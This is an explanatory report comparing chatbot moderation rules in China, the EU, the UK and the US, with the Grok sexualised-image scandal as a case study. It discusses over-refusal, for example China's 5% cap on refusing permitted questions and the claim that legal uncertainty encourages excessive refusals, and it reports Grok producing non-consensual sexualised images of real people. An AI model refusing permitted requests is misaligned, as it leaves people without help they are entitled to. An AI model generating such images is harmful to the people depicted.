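NIST never published the report on the exercise. A participant confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025), and hints at a political reason by noting that the date was January 2025, when a new administration took office. The Decoder relays a claim from unnamed people that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with that administration. NIST and its parent department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been very difficult under the previous administration too, so the change of government may not be the whole explanation.

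NIST did publish a report on a related pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes tests of seven applications from five organisations, using scenarios about meals, travel and television spoilers. Companies can learn about testing methods from it, but they can't use the unpublished findings to fix their products or write clearer categories.

In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main AI risk framework, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), to which AI 600-1 is a companion. NIST is revising the framework, according to a notice on the document. The White House plan also called for red-teaming much like the 2024 exercise.

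The instruction names the main framework, but AI 600-1 covers similar subjects. Its 12 risks include large-scale misinformation, harmful bias and environmental damage, so NIST may well have to revise the text on those too.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists another task from the plan, to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Political leaders can influence public standards as well as criticise private ones, even when neither are legally binding.

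### Whose standards?

Critics of private control ask why a few companies should define unacceptable speech for everyone who uses their models. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor quoted by Global News, distinguishes between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and a company whose own model produces it. This gives companies a good reason to set stricter rules for chatbots than for posts. It also means each company has to decide what it is willing to say on every subject people ask about.

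Some of the categories give companies wide discretion. NVIDIA's standard list includes "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy", so an app developer who uses its guard model with that list may block political messages under a definition that few users will read. A government order to remove the word "misinformation" from NIST's framework does not change NVIDIA's list.

Companies can reply that their customers control most of the rules. Under OpenAI's chain of command, app developers and users may change many defaults, and anyone can write a new policy for gpt-oss-safeguard. This is a good answer for developers with the time and skill to write a policy, but a weaker one for people who use the finished app and can't change the developer's choices.

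Public red-teaming could give ordinary people more influence, but taking part in a test doesn't necessarily let them decide what it measures. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) draws on 26 interviews and observations at three public events to examine who defines problematic behaviour, and whether organisers treat the public as people to protect or as a resource. Participants in the 2024 exercise could criticise NIST's categories, but they had no power to change them or to have their report published.

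Another objection is that the lists reflect too few cultures. Kennedy and colleagues argue that popular lists of harms are too general to apply directly in places with different norms and ways of speaking. A category such as hate may be relevant everywhere, but a tester in Jakarta and one in Chicago would need different examples of insults. A translated American list would miss many local insults and include some that mean nothing to local users.

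In late 2024 Humane Intelligence and Singapore's media and technology regulator had people in nine countries test models for bias in their own languages. The exercise produced data for new benchmarks, which Singapore's government is developing further. AILuminate's safety benchmark can't serve this purpose, because it excludes bias and has public results only in English and French.

Nandwana and colleagues agree that no single list suits every culture, product and age group. An operator in Indonesia could supply Roblox Guard with rules written for Indonesian users. But even if local people wrote those rules well, the model might enforce them less reliably than rules like those it was trained on.

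## What do laws require of moderation?

Companies write most of the rules for their models, but governments have begun to limit their choices. As of December 2026, governments differ mainly in how much they prescribe. China tells providers how to test a model and what score it must reach. The EU requires companies to find and reduce the risks of the most capable models and the largest online services. The UK's main online safety law covers only some chatbots, and the US has several narrow rules but no general law on what a chatbot may say.

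### China's pass marks

Since August 2023, China has required companies to file with the authorities any AI services that could influence public opinion. The filing includes a safety assessment, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how to carry one out. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that wants the authorities to accept its filing has a strong reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with universities and state bodies.

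The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

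To prepare for the assessment, a provider collects at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates monthly. It also writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The tests use samples of this material and of the training data.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
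| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last row is unusual because it limits over-refusal. A provider cannot pass with a model that refuses everything, or even one that avoids politics, because the questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

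But the answers to such questions must also avoid harming the national image, so a model has to discuss Chinese politics without saying anything the authorities would object to, which is harder than refusing. The 5% limit on refusals helps people get answers, but those answers may not be frank.

A model can fail every question about a particular risk and still pass, because the pass mark applies to all the risks together and allows 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. Only 20 of the 2,000 test questions have to cover privacy, for example. If a provider included no more than that, a model that failed all of them would lose one percentage point. It could fail ten risks of this size completely and still score 90%, provided it answered everything else acceptably.

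The provider also writes its own questions, so writing difficult ones makes its test harder to pass. MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its official prompts secret. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse, short of the 95% mark, would also pass by chance about one time in ten with a random sample of 300.

### What changed from the earlier version

The 2025 standard builds on a technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, which had the same pass marks. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) shows that some of the earlier rules were more rigid. If a user entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row, or five times in a day, the provider had to take measures such as suspending the service. The new standard lets the provider choose the number, but the provider must tell users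 what will happen if they reach it.

A fixed limit on flagged messages is easy to check but can be badly unfair. Suppose a provider's classifier wrongly flags 1% of a user's harmless messages, and the user sends 100 of them in a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least five false alarms is only about 0.3%. For a historian whose harmless messages are wrongly flagged 10% of the time, the chance is about 98%. Providers that set their own limits can account for such differences, but they are not required to.

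TC260-003 required at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign an in-house assessment. The 2025 version adds instructions for checking each requirement, such as how many records an assessor should examine. It also covers models that run on a user's own device, where software must check the answers against a keyword list and keep safety logs. This gives some protection outside the provider's servers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it independently can leave the software out.

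Neither version sets a minimum score for resistance to jailbreaks. The assessor checks that the provider has a system for detecting malicious inputs and keeps records of it. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to the risk of AI helping to create malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the list of 31 risks does not mention them. A Chinese provider could therefore meet every numerical target without showing that its model withstands the kind of attack Anthropic pays outsiders to attempt.

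CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### China's rules for artificial companions

On 15 July 2026 China introduced further rules for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as an app that plays the part of a girlfriend. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules exclude customer service, work assistants and education, so they would not cover the chat assistant of a shop that sells cleaning products.

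Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members. A child under 14 needs a guardian's consent to use any other service of this kind. Providers must display a reminder of how long the user has been talking after every two hours of continuous use. They must also avoid flattering users excessively or making them emotionally dependent.

The rules are unusually specific about what a provider must do after it detects danger. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If a user's life seems to be at risk, the provider must intervene and promptly notify a guardian or emergency contact. Providers therefore have to act on a high classifier score, and a false alarm may lead a company to tell a user's guardian or emergency contact about a private conversation.

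A provider must assess its service before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial internet regulators review the assessments every year, and app stores must check that a provider has completed its paperwork before listing its app.

The fines are small for a large company. The maximum is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct problems, and 200,000 yuan for violations that harm someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, which would be a far more serious threat.

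### Risk management in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on the most capable ones, which it presumes include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to defeat their safeguards, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms that could spread widely. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

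A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. It names four risks that they must always consider: weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. Each company that signs writes its own safety framework, including the level of risk it considers acceptable. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can challenge that judgment, but the code sets no fixed threshold like China's 90%.

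The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties affect how carefully a company prevents its chatbot from helping with a biological weapon much more than whether the chatbot answers a novelist's question about poison. A developer may decide that blocking such questions reduces a systemic risk, but the Act does not require it to block any particular question.

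Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI tools that "nudify" people by making intimate images of them without their consent. It has also banned the use of AI to generate child sexual abuse material. The ban followed the scandal over Grok's images, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed more regulation or better enforcement of its existing rules.

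### ChatGPT as a search engine

The main existing law was the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), written for online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot classified this way.

The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it can search the web as well as respond to prompts.

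OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. It must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors or users' mental health. An outside auditor must check its compliance every year, and approved researchers can request data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules.

Access to companies' records could help outsiders fill gaps in the evidence about guardrails. Researchers usually have to test a chatbot with prompts they invent, while the company knows how often its classifiers trigger and what happens next. An auditor with those records might find, for example, that the software detects most suicidal users but that the conversation rarely changes as a result.

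It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation applies to the search function, which is only part of how people use ChatGPT. If someone asks which cleaning products they should never mix, ChatGPT might search the web or rely on what it learned in training. The answer could be the same, and equally harmful if wrong, but an answer from training has a much weaker connection to a search engine.

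The Commission's powers over ChatGPT may extend beyond search. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* expects other assistants that search the web to face the same treatment if they have enough users. It also warns that the DSA's duties do not fit neatly with those in the AI Act, so OpenAI may have to assess overlapping risks under both laws.

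### Which chatbots UK law covers

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services rather than AI models. It applies to a chatbot if users can share its output with other users on the same service, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act, even if it gives a teenager dangerous advice. The cleaning shop's assistant is probably outside it.

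Companies that run covered content-sharing services must assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to protect users from it and remove it quickly when they learn of it. Services that provide pornography must use effective age checks to keep children out. Search services have their own duties. The Act can therefore cover one function of a chatbot without applying to everything the chatbot writes.

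Because of this distinction, the Act treats two versions of Grok differently. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains that xAI created Grok as a general assistant and X built a version into its social network. If Grok posts an illegal image on X, the Act treats the image as content on a platform. The regulator has a much weaker basis for action if the standalone Grok app creates the same image for one user.

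In February 2026, Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, described limits on how the Act applies to AI chatbots. The government had by then confirmed plans to ban nudification tools. In *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, Burton reports doubts about whether such a ban would cover a general-purpose system like Grok. A narrow definition would miss any product that can undress people in photos but has other uses, while a broad one could cover almost every image generator.

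### Narrower rules in the US

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

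The Act mostly deals with images after someone has published them. It does not require an image generator to refuse a request. The 48-hour rule applies to platforms that host users' posts, not to private conversations with a chatbot. Even a platform that meets the deadline may leave an image online long enough for thousands of people to copy it.

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots more directly. Since January 2026, it has required operators to have a published procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide. The procedure must include referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it has to remind them every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break. It also has to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them.

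From July 2027, California's law requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The figure will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean either good detection or many distressed users. The law also lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a company with many users could owe more in California than under China's companion rules.

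The federal government also influences moderation as a customer. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and may have to pay to replace the model.

Neither requirement has an obvious test. People disagree about what a neutral answer on abortion would contain, and a model that refused to discuss the subject might satisfy no one. The order allows suppliers to show how they handle ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations. Disclosure makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but it is evidence of what the company intended rather than how the model behaves.

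The newest federal initiative is a voluntary White House accord with no legal force. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it in September 2026, the Associated Press reported. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and may lead to useful checks.

### Who is responsible for the answer?

American companies also have to consider lawsuits, and courts have not settled how far the law protects them. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website is generally not liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory comment on Facebook, the victim usually has to sue the user.

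Section 230 fits chatbot answers badly because it does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the content, and the company's own model writes the answers. The company could still argue that the user requested the answer and that the model learned from other people's text. During oral argument at the Supreme Court in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection, but the Court has not decided the question.

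A second defence is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, raised this defence when a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the case.

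Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech or more like a product feature matters for moderation laws as well as for compensation. If it is protected speech, a law that forbids the chatbot to discuss a lawful subject would be very difficult to defend. If it is more like a product feature, a court could ask whether the company designed it with reasonable care, and the guardrails would be important evidence. A company that had ignored its own classifier's warnings about a suicidal user would be in a worse position than one whose classifier had failed to detect the risk.

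Uncertainty about Section 230 probably strengthens companies' legal incentive to refuse too many requests. China's 5% limit at least gives companies some incentive to refuse fewer.

### What regulators did about Grok's images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports an estimate from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 140 a minute. Vergnolle adds that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

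X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers, then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. X said Grok would no longer undress real people in places where this is illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk*, 2026).

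Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It can also ask a court to disrupt a service's business in the UK.

Nine months later, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X did, it must first send the company a provisional decision and let it respond. This protects X from a hasty judgment but also means any fine will come long after the images spread.

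Ofcom has achieved more through discussions with the companies. In its October update, Ofcom says SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, blocked the standalone Grok service from generating or showing images of real people in revealing clothing. The company did this even though a gap in the law had prevented Ofcom from investigating the creation of illegal images in standalone Grok. It later restricted pornographic images for UK users and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with them.

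The investigation also found that X had left some age-restricted pornography accessible to users who had not proved they were adults. X has since changed its checks. But agreements of this kind depend on continued cooperation, and a later owner or manager might be less willing to keep them.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Bellissens identifies Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act as the basis for these duties (*European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). An official told reporters that X's early changes had not convinced the Commission.

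According to Vergnolle, X's risk reports had never mentioned Grok. If so, the Commission has unusually clear evidence for part of its case, because it is easier to check whether a report mentions a product than to judge whether a safeguard was adequate. The case was still open in early December. A penalty is a realistic possibility, since the Commission has fined companies under the DSA, including €550 million for the shopping site AliExpress in July 2026.

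Other authorities acted faster. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. A block stops the harm on that service at once, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for other things. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded two days later that xAI stop producing the images. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule could not help then, because platforms did not have to comply until May.

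It is hard to tell which of these actions changed Grok, because X faced investigations, blocks and intense publicity within the same few weeks. The changes also did not fully solve the problem. Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

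A Chinese-style pass mark might also have missed the weakness. Unauthorised use of someone's likeness is one of the risks that needs only 20 test questions out of 2,000, so a model could fail all 20 and still pass. Averaging over many risks is a poor safeguard because millions of users could then find the one the model handles badly and concentrate on it.

### Which rules can anyone measure?

Most of these laws combine a few things that an outsider can count with others that require judgment.

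| Rule | Can be counted | Needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Sample sizes and refusal rates | Whether an answer harms the national image |
| China's companion rules | Reminders every two hours | Whether a user is too dependent |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Whether the developer has assessed the risks | How much risk is acceptable |
| EU Digital Services Act | Whether the yearly audit took place | Whether the safeguards are adequate |
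| UK Online Safety Act | Whether a risk assessment exists | Whether its conclusions are sound |
| US Take It Down Act | Removal within 48 hours | Whether the request is valid |
| California's SB 243 | Reminders every three hours | Whether measures for minors are reasonable |

China comes closest to a measurable standard for a model's answers, but its percentages can seem more precise than they are. Two assessors who disagree about what harms the national image can count different numbers of unacceptable answers in the same set. A provider can also predict which interpretation the authorities will prefer, and has every reason to adopt it. Companies in the EU and the UK have more freedom to choose their safeguards, but they may learn only after a long investigation that their choice was inadequate.

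Compliance with a deadline is easier to measure than the quality of a decision. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within an average of 24 hours, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X's first quarterly figures met both targets, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively the company removed the illegal material.

Suppose X receives 1,000 reports, of which 400 concern illegal posts. It could review every report within a day, wrongly dismiss 200 of the illegal posts and still meet both promises. To check whether X's decisions are correct, Ofcom would need independent experts to review a sample of them. Ofcom says it is comparing X's figures with its own tests.

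The same approach would work for chatbots. A regulator could test them with its own secret questions, set a separate pass mark for each serious risk and limit how often they refuse harmless requests. It would still have to decide what counts as harmful, but companies could no longer write their own test or use an average score to hide a failure on one risk. China's standard and AILuminate each do part of this already.

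Measuring resistance to attack would be harder. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test their safeguards against attack, but it sets no minimum time that a guardrail must withstand an expert, and any such minimum would quickly go out of date. A law could more easily set a deadline for fixing a known jailbreak, as the Take It Down Act does for removing an image.
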